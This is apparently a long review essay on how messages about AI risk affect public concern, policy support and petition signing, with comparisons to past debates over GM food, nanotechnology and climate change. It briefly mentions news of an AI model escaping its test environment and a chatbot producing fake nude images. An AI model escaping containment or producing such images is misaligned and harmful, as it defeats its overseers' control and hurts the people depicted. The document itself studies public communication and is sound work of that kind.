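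The rounds involved different people, so the counterarguments may not be the only reason for the difference. If they are, a campaign that tests its message alone will learn only how the message performs when nobody argues against it. The message might raise concern in the survey but lower it on a television panel, where somebody replies. The experiment with benefit and risk articles has the same limitation, because each participant read only one side.

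The Harvard event is a partial exception. The audience's average estimate rose even though Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. But Soares could answer every objection on the spot. One reader of AI Impacts' post proposed doing the same in writing, by following each counterargument with a reply. Kestin and Soares suggest that the point about human writing might explain why two of the experts lowered their estimates, though with only two people it could easily be chance.

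### Experts, executives and news outlets

Of the eleven texts AI Impacts tested, the one about expert opinion did worst at raising participants' estimates of the risk, although advocates often cite experts to support warnings about AI. A commenter suggested that this was because the text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to human extinction, and many participants had started higher. Someone who had said 20% might have learned that experts were alarmed by 5% and lowered their own estimate to match.

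Wilson's text on expert opinion cited a similar 5% figure and an open letter signed by more than 1,000 technology leaders, but it did not finish last for concern. Wilson asked about worry, while AI Impacts asked for a probability. This difference may matter because 5% is low for a forecast but frightening as a chance of human extinction. Although these tests included neither approach, a campaign that quotes experts might do better to report that they are worried, or to compare 5% with a risk people already refuse to accept, such as a plane with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing.

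The choice of expert may matter as well, since liberals in the Engagious groups found technology executives' warnings more convincing than conservatives did.

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory compared seven news items, each with 50 American readers or viewers. After an Economist item, 52% named AI for the first time or ranked it higher among extinction threats, compared with about 30% after two Fox News items. Concern rose by 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale after the Economist item and by 0.7 and 0.9 after the Fox items. More than 80% of participants trusted The Economist at least somewhat, compared with 55% and 62% for Fox in its two groups. The Observatory suggests that reputable outlets are more persuasive.

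But each outlet carried a different story. The Fox video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, rather than a scientist explaining the danger. Two of the articles came from Time. One, in which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for shutting AI development down, raised the average estimated chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, more than any other item. The other raised it by about 4 points, no more than the Fox article did. Since both appeared in Time, trust in the outlet can't explain the difference between them.

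A fair test of whether the messenger matters would print the same article under different names. An online experiment about AI's effects on the environment came close to this, with the message coming from either a scientist or a journalist. The messenger made very little difference. It may matter more for messages about extinction, where readers have less experience of their own to judge by, or when readers actively dislike the messenger.

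### Fear, hope and a single victim

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe if people misused it or it got out of control. The fear version focused on the risks, the hope version described promising ways to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from one to the other.

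The fear article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among those who read the fear article, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third as large as in the control group. Readers also found the fear article less credible, which seems to have limited its effect. A campaign that repeats frightening messages could become less persuasive over time if people stop believing the source.

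Readers were randomly assigned to articles, which makes this better evidence than the before-and-after tests. But each emotion had only one article, as a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out, so a difference in clarity or detail, rather than emotion, could have produced the result. The student also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. All three articles raised support for regulation, and the differences between them were not significant, although the automatic summary under the post gives the impression that hope raised it more.

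German research found a smaller role for fear. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments run in August 2025. In one, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that stressed either progress or risk, then talked to a chatbot about an unrelated subject. The progress article left people less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot slightly more, but the article had no detectable overall effect on trust. In the other experiment, neither fear nor hope explained why readers of a positive article trusted AI more. Trust in a chatbot differs from belief in a catastrophe, so these findings may conflict less with the Oxford results than they seem to.

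Some participants in these experiments answered carelessly. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every question in more than one block. That would have removed about three-quarters of the participants, so they relaxed the rule before analysing the data.

Describing one person a risk has hurt can also make the risk feel real. In an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, each participant read a short story about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics about the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, but the versions with a victim raised it more. Readers also rated the victim stories as more vivid, and the researchers' analysis suggests that vividness explains the difference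 in concern.

This comparison is cleaner than most because the two versions dealt with the same risk. But the researchers did not control how vivid each reader found a story, and some people may have called it vivid because they were more upset by it.

The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. It was set in the future, while the others were based on news reports. This qualifies the advice from focus groups to start with real events, since an invented story can also be concrete if it is about a particular person. Extinction is harder to present this way because it would have billions of victims, and a story about one of them may make readers think of a single murder instead.

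### Describing AI as if it were human

Critics of AI coverage often object that words such as "thinks" and "decides" make people overestimate the technology. Hou and colleagues tested this in the main part of their study, between January and May 2026. They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the packets described the systems in human terms and half did not. One version said that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them".

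Both before and after, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society. The researchers compared the changes in the two groups. They found evidence that the wording had no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, and the result for the other was inconclusive. This is a stronger result than failing to find a difference, because a Bayes factor can show evidence for no effect as well as for an effect.

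Hou and colleagues assigned participants at random and compared their responses before and after reading the messages, which makes this one of the better designed tests of AI messages. The study was a single sitting, and they acknowledge that years of hearing about thinking machines could have an effect that half an hour does not. They also excluded people who scored below seven out of nine on a reading test, so the results apply to attentive readers.

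The finding seems to conflict with the FrameWorks Institute's advice not to describe AI as having its own intentions. But FrameWorks had told its participants that AI is not conscious, which is a factual claim and not just a choice of verb. Hou's Doomsday readers fit this pattern. The content of what they read changed some of their opinions, and they then used more human-like language to describe a conversation with a chatbot.

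Wording did affect trust in AI in Silva Luna and colleagues' other experiment. The researchers gave 862 Germans an article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article stressed either progress or risk. With plain wording, readers of the progress version trusted AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale than readers of the risk version. This gap almost disappeared when the article described the chatbot as precise and objective, or as warm and empathetic. Both descriptions raised trust among readers of the risk version but not among readers of the progress version, though the result for warmth could be due to chance.

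The two studies are compatible because Hou and colleagues changed the grammar of neutral explanations, while the other study tested compliments, such as calling a chatbot precise or empathetic. A campaigner probably doesn't need to worry about writing that an AI "decided" to do something, but describing the same system as highly accurate could weaken the warning.

### What researchers randomised, and for how long

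Randomised experiments have tested the effects of theme, emotional tone and human-like language in messages about AI's risks, though the test of tone used only one article for each tone. The evidence on expert opinion, news outlets and counterarguments is weaker because it comes from comparing different stories, small groups or successive rounds of a poll.

These researchers all asked for opinions in the same sitting, or in Harvard's case on the same evening, and none followed up weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but it did not check whether its own did. An effect of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale is small even before any of it fades, and nobody knows whether a reader who raised an estimate from 10% to 15% would still say 15% weeks later.

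Public awareness of AI risk has also grown since the older tests. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans in December 2022 to name three possible causes of human extinction, 7% named AI, robots or computers. That share rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, according to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. With about 300 Prolific respondents in the survey, the figures are rough, as the Observatory acknowledges, but the increase is too large to be due to sampling error.

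Most people in the first media tests were therefore new to the idea, or at least had not thought of it unprompted. If newcomers change their minds more than people who know the arguments, as the Harvard results suggest, the same articles might be less persuasive today. They might also be more persuasive, because readers who have heard about a model escaping from its test environment have one less reason to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

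## Which AI messages move people to act, back a policy or change a vote

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Reading a pessimistic statement about AI's effect on jobs increased participants' support for government action but did not make them more willing to sign a petition asking for it. Most of the experiments on belief and concern would have missed this difference because they measured only opinions.

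### Saying you will sign, and signing

Battiston's team preregistered the experiment and ran it in October and early November 2024. They wrote three statements by a fictional politician about AI and automation. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised some policies of each kind. Each participant read one statement or, in the control group, none. The table compares each group with the control group, in which 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

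| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2.6 points fewer | 3 points fewer |
| Balanced | 4 points more | 3.5 points fewer |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points more | No significant change |

Participants could pick one of three petitions, which matched the three statements, and follow a link to the real petition on Change.org at the end of the survey. Almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. The researchers calculate that 3% of the American population would be 6.8 million signatures, but getting that many would require showing every American a survey about AI and a link to the petition.

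The table shows effects on intentions. Only about 340 people signed on the website, too few to compare four groups usefully. Even if the pessimistic statement had raised real signatures by a quarter, from 3% to 3.75%, the difference would have been within the margin of error.

According to the paper's subtitle, politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential". That fits the results for the optimistic and balanced statements but not the pessimistic one, which is closest to what a campaign for regulation would use. The optimistic statement made people 2.3 points less likely to choose the pessimistic petition, which might please an AI company. Among people who signed a petition on the website, 52% chose the balanced one, which asked the government to promote AI as well as protect workers. Another 36% chose the pessimistic petition and 12% chose the optimistic one.

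Wanting politicians to act also didn't always mean wanting particular measures. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies. Reading any politician's thoughts on AI may have been enough to make these policies seem more relevant. A campaign for a specific law would therefore need to ask people about that law.

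A couple of months later the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. Donald Trump had won the American election in the meantime and the German government had fallen, which may have made people forget a short statement about robots. But with roughly 750 people per group, the second survey could have been too small to detect an effect that had shrunk by half.

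### The Social Change Lab trial

Battiston's team compared ways of talking about one harm. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, proposed comparing several harms to see which would get people to act. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding bid on Manifund, describes an experiment with eight randomised conditions, using texts about job losses, AI warfare, surveillance, existential risk and other harms. The lab would then measure people's intentions and whether they took action, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

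*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a preregistered trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The trial scored willingness to act on an index that runs up to 100. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The lab also gave participants a real petition calling for AI to be regulated, and more than one in four signed it.

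The post doesn't explain how the lab built the index, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers set the best-performing harm at 100 and scaled the others to match. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. If the environmental text persuaded an extra 5% of readers to sign, compared with a control group, and the extinction text an extra 0.7%, their scores would be 100 and 14. Effects of 20% and 2.8% would give the same scores, so a campaign can't tell from the index how many people each text would persuade.

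The index might instead average several measures, each scaled from 0 for the lowest-scoring harm to 100 for the highest-scoring. If so, extinction was at or near the bottom on most of them, possibly by a small margin. Either way, the index ranks the harms but doesn't show how much a campaign would gain by switching from one to another.

Small differences could also be due to chance. If the trial kept the eight conditions in the funding bid, each group had about 430 people. With about a quarter of them signing, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. Chance could easily explain the environmental text's 4.3-point lead over the extinction text in the first example, but not its 17.2-point lead in the second.

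The total number of signatures doesn't settle this, because it combines people who read about different harms. Over 25% of the British participants signed, compared with about 3% of Battiston's, but this doesn't show that British people are eight times as willing to sign. Public concern may have grown between 2024 and 2026. But Battiston's participants also had to leave the survey and sign on another website, and even one extra step can lose a lot of people.

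### Anger, timing and the news

The lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act on harms happening now and on harms to others, especially people they feel responsible for. These findings would help explain the low score for extinction, which many people consider distant and which gives them nobody in particular to protect.

However, the researchers randomised only the texts people read. People who get angry about an AI harm may be the sort who sign petitions anyway, in which case making a calm person angry might achieve little. A better test would give two groups the same facts about the same harm, with only one version worded to provoke anger. It could include extinction, since a message about companies risking everyone's lives without asking them gives readers an obvious target for anger. The Oxford experiment on emotional tone compared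 fear with hope but didn't test anger.

The ranking may also depend on what is in the news. The lab noticed a surge of anger about child safety in people's written answers at the height of the scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, producing fake nude images. News about AI catastrophe could cause a similar surge about extinction. Six months after the trial, 63% of Americans in one poll feared that AI could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). That poll covered a different country and used a different question, so it doesn't show that the British ranking has changed, but a campaign planning for 2027 would be wise to repeat the trial first.

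Another of the lab's results suggests that a harm can alarm people without being the one most likely to move them to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, an article about a protest in London, reports the lab's finding that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. A campaigner who tested only for alarm might have focused on weapons and overlooked the environment.

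### Do worries about jobs lead to action?

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* calls job loss's score of only 58 surprising, because people so often name job loss first when asked about AI, and concludes that caring about a harm doesn't always lead to action. That is probably true, but a comparison with the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues shows that the score for jobs is weak evidence for it.

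| Harm | Stated appeal: place in the Seismic Foundation's American ranking | Willingness to act: Social Change Lab's British index |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | Not included | 100 |
| Job loss | First of six | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | Not included | 38 |
| Extinction | Last of six | 14 |

Only two harms in the table, jobs and extinction, appear in both studies, and jobs ranked higher in both. Jobs may have lost first place in Britain only because the lab added a stronger message there.

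Relationships are a better example of an issue that worries people without moving them to act. In a separate Seismic survey, people worried more about AI replacing human relationships than about job loss, but relationships scored 20 points below jobs on the lab's index. The trial didn't include a text about children and AI companions, which the founder suspects would have done much better.

The best evidence on jobs comes from Battiston's experiment, where the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention but did not make participants more willing to sign. They may have thought, like many people in Seismic's focus groups, that it was up to them to retrain. The sample included 3,979 Americans and was representative by age, gender and region, although the founder writes that the United States has no representative experiment on what causes people to mobilise. However, the statements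 covered only the economic effects of AI and automation.

Messages about environmental harm may do well because people can see what to do about it. Someone who objects to a data centre can go to a planning meeting, and there is no equivalent meeting about superintelligence. More than 800 community groups in 49 American states are organising against data centres, according to the same post, and local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. Most of these people are worried about water, noise and electricity bills, so their activism doesn't show that they would also act for rules on how companies train and test AI models.

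The founder also compares the February 2026 London march by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction and drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But the march's turnout doesn't measure the appeal of the extinction message alone. Transformer reports that PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies on AI, and that marchers talked about data centres, water and stolen artwork as well as human survival. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people.

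Marching also takes more effort than signing. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, an online petition asking Congress for AI safety legislation, had 29,455 signatures by late October 2026, sixteen times as many as the Pennsylvania petition on data centres. It would be just as wrong to apply the founder's method here and conclude that extinction is the better message, because Care2 was asking a whole country and the Pennsylvania petition a small town. Nobody knows how many people would have signed Care2's petition if its headline had been about jobs.

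### Electricity and support for regulation

Messages about environmental harm did well in Britain. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) used a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans to measure how far such messages shift support for a policy. A negative text said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland. A positive text said that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% when combined with other policies. A control group read neither.

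People who read the negative text rated AI's expected effect on the environment 29.4 points lower, on average, than the control group did, on a scale from −100 to 100. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by only 5.4 points, from 41.7 to about 47, on a scale of the same length.

Even the 5.4 points are somewhat uncertain. The researchers had preregistered the direction of the effect, so they could legitimately use a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in that direction. It gave a p-value of 0.027. A standard two-sided test would have given about 0.054, just missing the usual 0.05 threshold, so a campaign shouldn't count on getting all 5.4 points.

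Given this result, a harm that scores 100 on Social Change Lab's index could still have only a modest effect on support for a law.

The positive text lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points, which was not significant, but it raised support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. Brodeur and his coauthors suggest that this effect was larger because the text was about energy use in buildings, which the subsidies would reduce. The negative text was about AI in general. If they are right, a campaign for compulsory safety tests before companies release a model should explain what can go wrong without those tests, because a general warning about AI might do little to raise support for them.

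Citing a scientific study rather than a news article clearly affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. But participants saw only phrases such as "a recent news article", with no name, face or newspaper title. The experiment therefore gives little guidance to a campaign choosing between spokespeople such as a nurse, a bishop or a former OpenAI employee.

### Videos that win support for a party

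*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, by the Democratic firm Blue Rose Research, combines survey experiments on over 1,000 social-media and influencer-style videos, run between January 2025 and March 2026. A chart shows how much each video increased support for Democrats. Blue Rose concludes that "AI-specific populism" did so more than any other topic.

The example script opens by forecasting, without a source, that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. The speaker accuses large corporations of planning to fire everyone and keep the profits, then offers an "American Stability Plan", paid for by corporations and billionaires. It would guarantee a new job to anyone who loses theirs to AI, protect incomes up to $250,000, provide free health insurance and keep people in their homes. The speaker says the other side "work for the bots" and tells the audience, "We work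 for you."

The video combines a threat, a villain and very generous promises, so the threat from AI may have contributed little to its appeal to voters. Blue Rose could check this by testing the same plan with a recession in place of AI. If free health insurance wins votes whatever the speaker blames, the result is better evidence that voters want health insurance than that they respond to warnings about AI.

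The slides also don't state how many points the AI videos added to Democratic support, how uncertain that figure is or how many of the 1,000 videos were about AI, all of which a reader would need to judge the claim. The number of AI videos matters because a topic with only a few could come first by luck. If each video's result had a standard error of three points, the average of 100 AI videos would have a standard error of 0.3 points, while the average of four would have one of 1.5 points. If most of the AI videos came late in the period, their advantage might also partly reflect voters being readier to switch to the Democrats at that time.

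A table elsewhere in the slides is a reason to be careful with surveys about AI and jobs. In March 2026, 56% of respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose their job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned that this would happen for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because losing a job for any reason includes losing it because of AI. Mentioning AI probably made job loss easier to imagine.

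Other research gives less reason to expect a swing in votes. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment in which candidates won less support by promising to protect workers from automation and AI than by promising to protect them from offshoring. The candidates in Toscano and Stone's experiment differed only in party and in their position on AI, while candidates in a real election also take positions on prices, immigration and abortion.

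### What political groups pay to broadcast

Campaigns' spending also suggests what they think works. The industry's side had a $125 million super PAC aligned with OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. To help counter it, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Yet in 2026, groups on both sides often ran advertisements that hardly mentioned AI.

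This suggests that their strategists expected other subjects to win more votes, which fits post-election polling in which almost nobody named AI as the reason for their vote. A group can help elect legislators who will vote its way on AI bills by running advertisements about the cost of living. The advertisements can also influence politicians who never appear in them. A member of Congress who sees a colleague lose after opposing the industry will know who paid for the advertisements, even if voters don't.

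Silence about AI is more informative when it comes from supporters of regulation than when it comes from the industry. The industry has good reason to keep quiet whatever its tests show, because most voters want more regulation and a public argument could make them care more about getting it. Supporters of regulation would usually benefit from that argument, so if they also avoid the subject, they probably doubt that it wins votes, at least in the districts where they are spending.

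The groups could be wrong, or right for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. A group that supports candidates from both parties can't use Blue Rose's script in a Republican primary. The advertisements weren't meant to raise support for a law or bring in volunteers, so they don't show whether a message about AI would do either. Without seeing the groups' private tests, outsiders can't tell whether the groups tried messages about AI and rejected them or followed the usual advice to talk about prices.

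### Why lead with extinction anyway?

A campaign for a law may not need to persuade a large share of the public. ControlAI, an advocacy group, used warnings about extinction to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. It did this with a team of three, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which otherwise argues that campaigners should stop leading with extinction. Its author thinks these warnings work on politicians but not on voters.

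The two audiences hear the message in different conditions. A participant in an online survey reads a short text alone and moves on, while a legislator at a briefing can object that it sounds like science fiction and get an answer. Legislators also know what they can do about the risk, since voting on laws is their job. Diffusion's finding that British listeners became more receptive to the runaway-risk message after some thought fits this explanation.

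Still, we can't tell whether a different message would have won as many as a hundred supporters, because nobody briefed a similar group of parliamentarians about jobs or children. The figure would also be more informative with the number of people ControlAI approached. Politicians give up little by publicly backing a campaign, and the British government's AI bill has stalled despite their support.

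Politicians may also respond to warnings of catastrophe because they fear blame. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) argues that they are especially afraid of being held responsible for a disaster if they had been warned and failed to act. A private briefing on extinction is such a warning, and a public one is harder to deny later. But Wiblin also thinks a public that considers AI extremely important is missing, and briefing legislators doesn't create one.

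People who work on AI safety disagree about which audience to reach first. *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes a body to research and teach communication about AI. One commenter on the proposal doubts that public engagement is the bottleneck and would start with policy audiences and professional groups. The author replies that governments respond to issues the public considers important, and that the time for them to act is running out. He admits that research is divided on whether public opinion influences policy. One well-known study found that economic elites dominate American policy, while a review of other studies found that public opinion influences it, especially when the issue is prominent.

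Another argument for messages about extinction is that people roused by everyday harms may stop campaigning once they have won. A company that loses a fight over a data centre can build it in another county and train the same model there. People who want to halt development of more powerful systems will have trouble getting that from a movement formed around electricity bills. The founder replies that incident reporting, independent testing and similar rules would help against both everyday harms and catastrophes, but he calls this overlap the least proven part of his case. The strongest evidence for his view comes from Engagious's July focus groups, where participants backed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

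Averages may also undervalue a message that strongly affects a few people. Suppose 1,000 people read about data centres, and 30 sign a petition but do nothing else. Another 1,000 read about extinction, and five sign, but two of them become volunteers who give up every weekend for years. A trial that counts signatures would rank the extinction message far lower, although the campaign might prefer the two volunteers. *Messages, frames and messengers* notes that many people in AI safety joined because of the extinction argument, which is partly why its poor results surprise them. A trial the size of Social Change Lab's would be too small to detect such people reliably. If two readers in every 1,000 became volunteers, a group of 430 would contain fewer than one on average.

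## What tests of messages about earlier technologies found

A few committed people can help a campaign more than many mild supporters, but they can also make the public look more one-sided than it is. The British government had this problem in 2003, when it asked the public whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. A few years later, American researchers tested how people react to information about nanotechnology, and others have since tested dozens of messages about climate change. Enough time has passed to compare the results for GM food and nanotechnology with what happened in public afterwards.

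### GM food: who turns up and who doesn't

The British debate, GM Nation?, ran in June and July 2003. The Open University's free course *Achieving public dialogue* describes how it worked. Workshops with people who were mostly not active on the issue helped set the questions. Six large regional meetings then led to hundreds of local ones. Anyone could attend a local meeting or fill in a feedback form. The organisers wanted to know whether the people at the meetings thought like everyone else, so they also recruited ten focus groups of ordinary people, which they called "narrow but deep". They turned away anyone who knew much about GM or had been involved in the controversy. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members looked into the subject in between.

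*UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, 2003) reports that observers at meetings in the UK debate on GM food counted five opponents of GM for every supporter or neutral person. The independent team evaluating the debate then commissioned a survey from the polling firm MORI, and Ipsos' *GM Food* reports the results. The figures from the feedback forms come from *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, published by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM.

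| Who took part | How they came to take part | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| 36,557 people who returned feedback forms | They chose to | 54% never wanted GM crops in the UK, and 2% would accept them in any circumstances |
| 77 members of the "narrow but deep" groups | The organisers recruited them | Most were uncertain, and they preferred delay to a permanent ban |
| 1,363 adults in MORI's survey | Interviewers visited a sample that matched the population | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither |

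The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the form asked about growing crops and MORI asked about food. But the people in the groups were clearly less certain than the people at the meetings. They often felt unable to give an opinion, and they were readier to believe that GM might produce cheaper medicines or help poor countries. McCarthy reported at the time that the industry's trade body claimed campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, and that the debate's chairman rejected the claim. Even if none were orchestrated, the forms came from people who cared enough to fill one in.

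The groups shared the wider public's unease and became more uneasy after two weeks of reading. They were more convinced of the medical benefits but more worried about all the main risks, especially how little anyone knew about the long-term effects on health. The debate's steering board concluded that the more people engage with GM, the harder their attitudes become.

That may be true, but the groups are weak evidence for it. They included only 77 people, and no comparison group met twice without doing any reading. The steering board also noted that most people relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties. Participants may have become more worried because they learned more about GM, or because much of what they found came from campaigners.

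In MORI's polls, opposition to GM food among the general public fell from 56% to 36% between February and the late summer of 2003. Support barely changed, so most people who stopped opposing GM food moved to having no view either way. Some of the fall may be due to the questionnaires, since the earlier polls were part of MORI's regular environmental surveys and the last was a survey about risk. In that last survey, 51% were concerned about GM food, compared with 37% the year before, when the question called it "genetically engineered". A campaigner could therefore have used MORI's figures to argue either that the public was calming down or that it was growing more alarmed.

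*On evaluating the GM Nation?*, a paper by the evaluation team, blames the debate's flaws on a lack of time, money and expertise. The team thought outright opposition was probably lower than the debate suggested. Politicians still cited the debate as if it were a poll. In March 2004 the Conservative MP John Whittingdale told the House of Commons that it had shown that 90% of the public opposed growing GM crops commercially, according to Hansard (2004), the official record. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, replied that nobody had intended it as a referendum.

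Beckett opposed GM beet and oilseed rape but approved one variety of GM maize in principle, subject to conditions. CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* reports that three weeks later the maize's maker, Bayer, gave up on growing it in Britain because the government's constraints made it "economically non viable". Opponents of GM got most of what they wanted, although only about a third of the public opposed GM food outright. In the MORI survey, 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate it. Beckett based her decision mainly on field trials, so we can't tell how much the debate contributed. But a merely cautious public will accept strict conditions, which can be enough to stop a product.

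### Nanotechnology: the same facts, opposite conclusions

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre. In the 2000s, polls found that the few Americans who said they knew about it were much more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some people inferred that the public would come to like nanotechnology as it learned more about the technology, an idea known as the familiarity hypothesis.

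For *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues studied about 1,850 Americans. They gave some participants balanced information about the technology's risks and benefits, and compared their views with those of participants who received none. About 80% of the sample had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits, according to a research brief by Pew Charitable Trusts (2009).

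The information divided people by their values and did not make them more favourable overall. People with pro-commerce values tended to see more benefit, while those with egalitarian or communitarian values, who are more willing to blame industry for inequality and pollution, tended to see more risk. Kahan argued that cause and effect had been confused in the polls. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), he explains that people who are enthusiastic about technology learn about new inventions first, so their enthusiasm made them knowledgeable.

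A campaign that looked only at the average could miss a division like this. Suppose 60% of business-minded people and 60% of egalitarians think the benefits of a technology outweigh the risks. After both groups read a leaflet, the share rises to 75% among the business-minded and falls to 45% among the egalitarians. If the groups are the same size, the overall figure is still 60%, and the campaign might decide the leaflet did nothing.

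In experiments on carbon nanotubes and GM food, published in 2011, James Druckman and Toby Bolsen found that adding facts to an argument made it little more persuasive. They also found that once people had a clear view, often shaped by the first frame they met, they interpreted later facts to fit it. For example, someone who first hears of nanotubes as a source of cheap energy may treat a later report of lung damage as a problem for engineers to fix, while someone who first hears of them as a health hazard may take the same report as proof that they are dangerous.

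*Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2015) reports survey experiments about nanotubes and fracking on nationally representative American samples. The researchers warned some participants that others might politicise the science, for example by exaggerating how uncertain it was. The warning weakened the effect of later politicisation, and information about what scientists agreed on then had more influence.

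But the public never split over nanotechnology as Kahan's experiment suggested it could. Companies put nanomaterials into sunscreens, clothes and electronics, and few people argued about it. This is consistent with the experiment, which showed how people would react to an argument about nanotechnology but not whether anyone would start one. Kahan's participants had to read about the risks and benefits, whereas most Americans probably never did, and no party made nanotechnology part of its identity.

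### Climate change: the name and the frame

Climate change did become a partisan issue, and researchers have studied much of its vocabulary. In an experiment published in 2011, the psychologists Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked Americans about either "global warming" or "climate change", the term that the pollster Frank Luntz had recommended to Republicans. Among Republicans, 44% agreed that global warming was happening, while 60% agreed that climate change was. The wording made almost no difference among Democrats (87% and 86%).

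Sixteen points is a large effect for a two-word change, but it doesn't show that the wording persuaded anyone. A Republican can think that the climate changes, as it always has, without thinking that it is getting warmer, so the two groups may have held the same beliefs and answered different questions. A campaign that switched to "climate change" would have found more people who agreed with it, but not necessarily more who wanted to cut emissions.

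Changing the frame has had less effect than many campaigners hoped. Environmental advocates have often recommended talking about health because they think people care more about their health than about wildlife. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a systematic review, found six studies of whether a health frame makes people intend to live more sustainably, and none found a significant effect compared with other frames or with no message. For advocacy, such as signing petitions, studies without random assignment found that people's intentions rose after they saw a health message, but randomised trials mostly found no difference. The before-and-after tests of AI messages could be misleading in the same way.

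The evidence on moral appeals is mixed. *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* had participants record each day in an app what they did about the climate. Those who received moral arguments had a 34% higher rate of civic and political action than the control group, but they recorded at least one such action on only two more days (18 of the 56, compared with 16). Looking up information about climate change and joining a campaign group both counted as actions. The experiment has the advantage of following people for eight weeks, when most message tests end within an hour.

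Other researchers have tried to reach conservatives through values such as loyalty and purity. In one large preregistered experiment, none of the three environmental messages built on these values narrowed the political gap. A more recent American test, described below, had better results with purity.

### Testing many messages at once

A health message tested in one experiment is hard to compare with a moral message tested in another, because the participants and questions differ. Behavioural scientists have therefore begun running megastudies, in which they randomly assign a very large number of people to many different messages and ask everyone the same questions. Three recent megastudies are about climate change.

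The largest test was *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which tested 11 short exercises and texts in 63 countries. Nearly 250 researchers recruited more than 59,000 people, according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). Scientists around the world proposed the messages, and 188 experts rated how promising they were, according to *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide in 60 countries*. Even so, the best message for belief in climate change raised it by only 2.3%, and the best one for policy support raised it by 2.6%.

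*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten strategies that other researchers had cited most often. The journal accepted the plan in August 2023, before it could know the results, so it could not reject the study for finding too little. The team first tried to replicate three famous strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they persuaded anyone.

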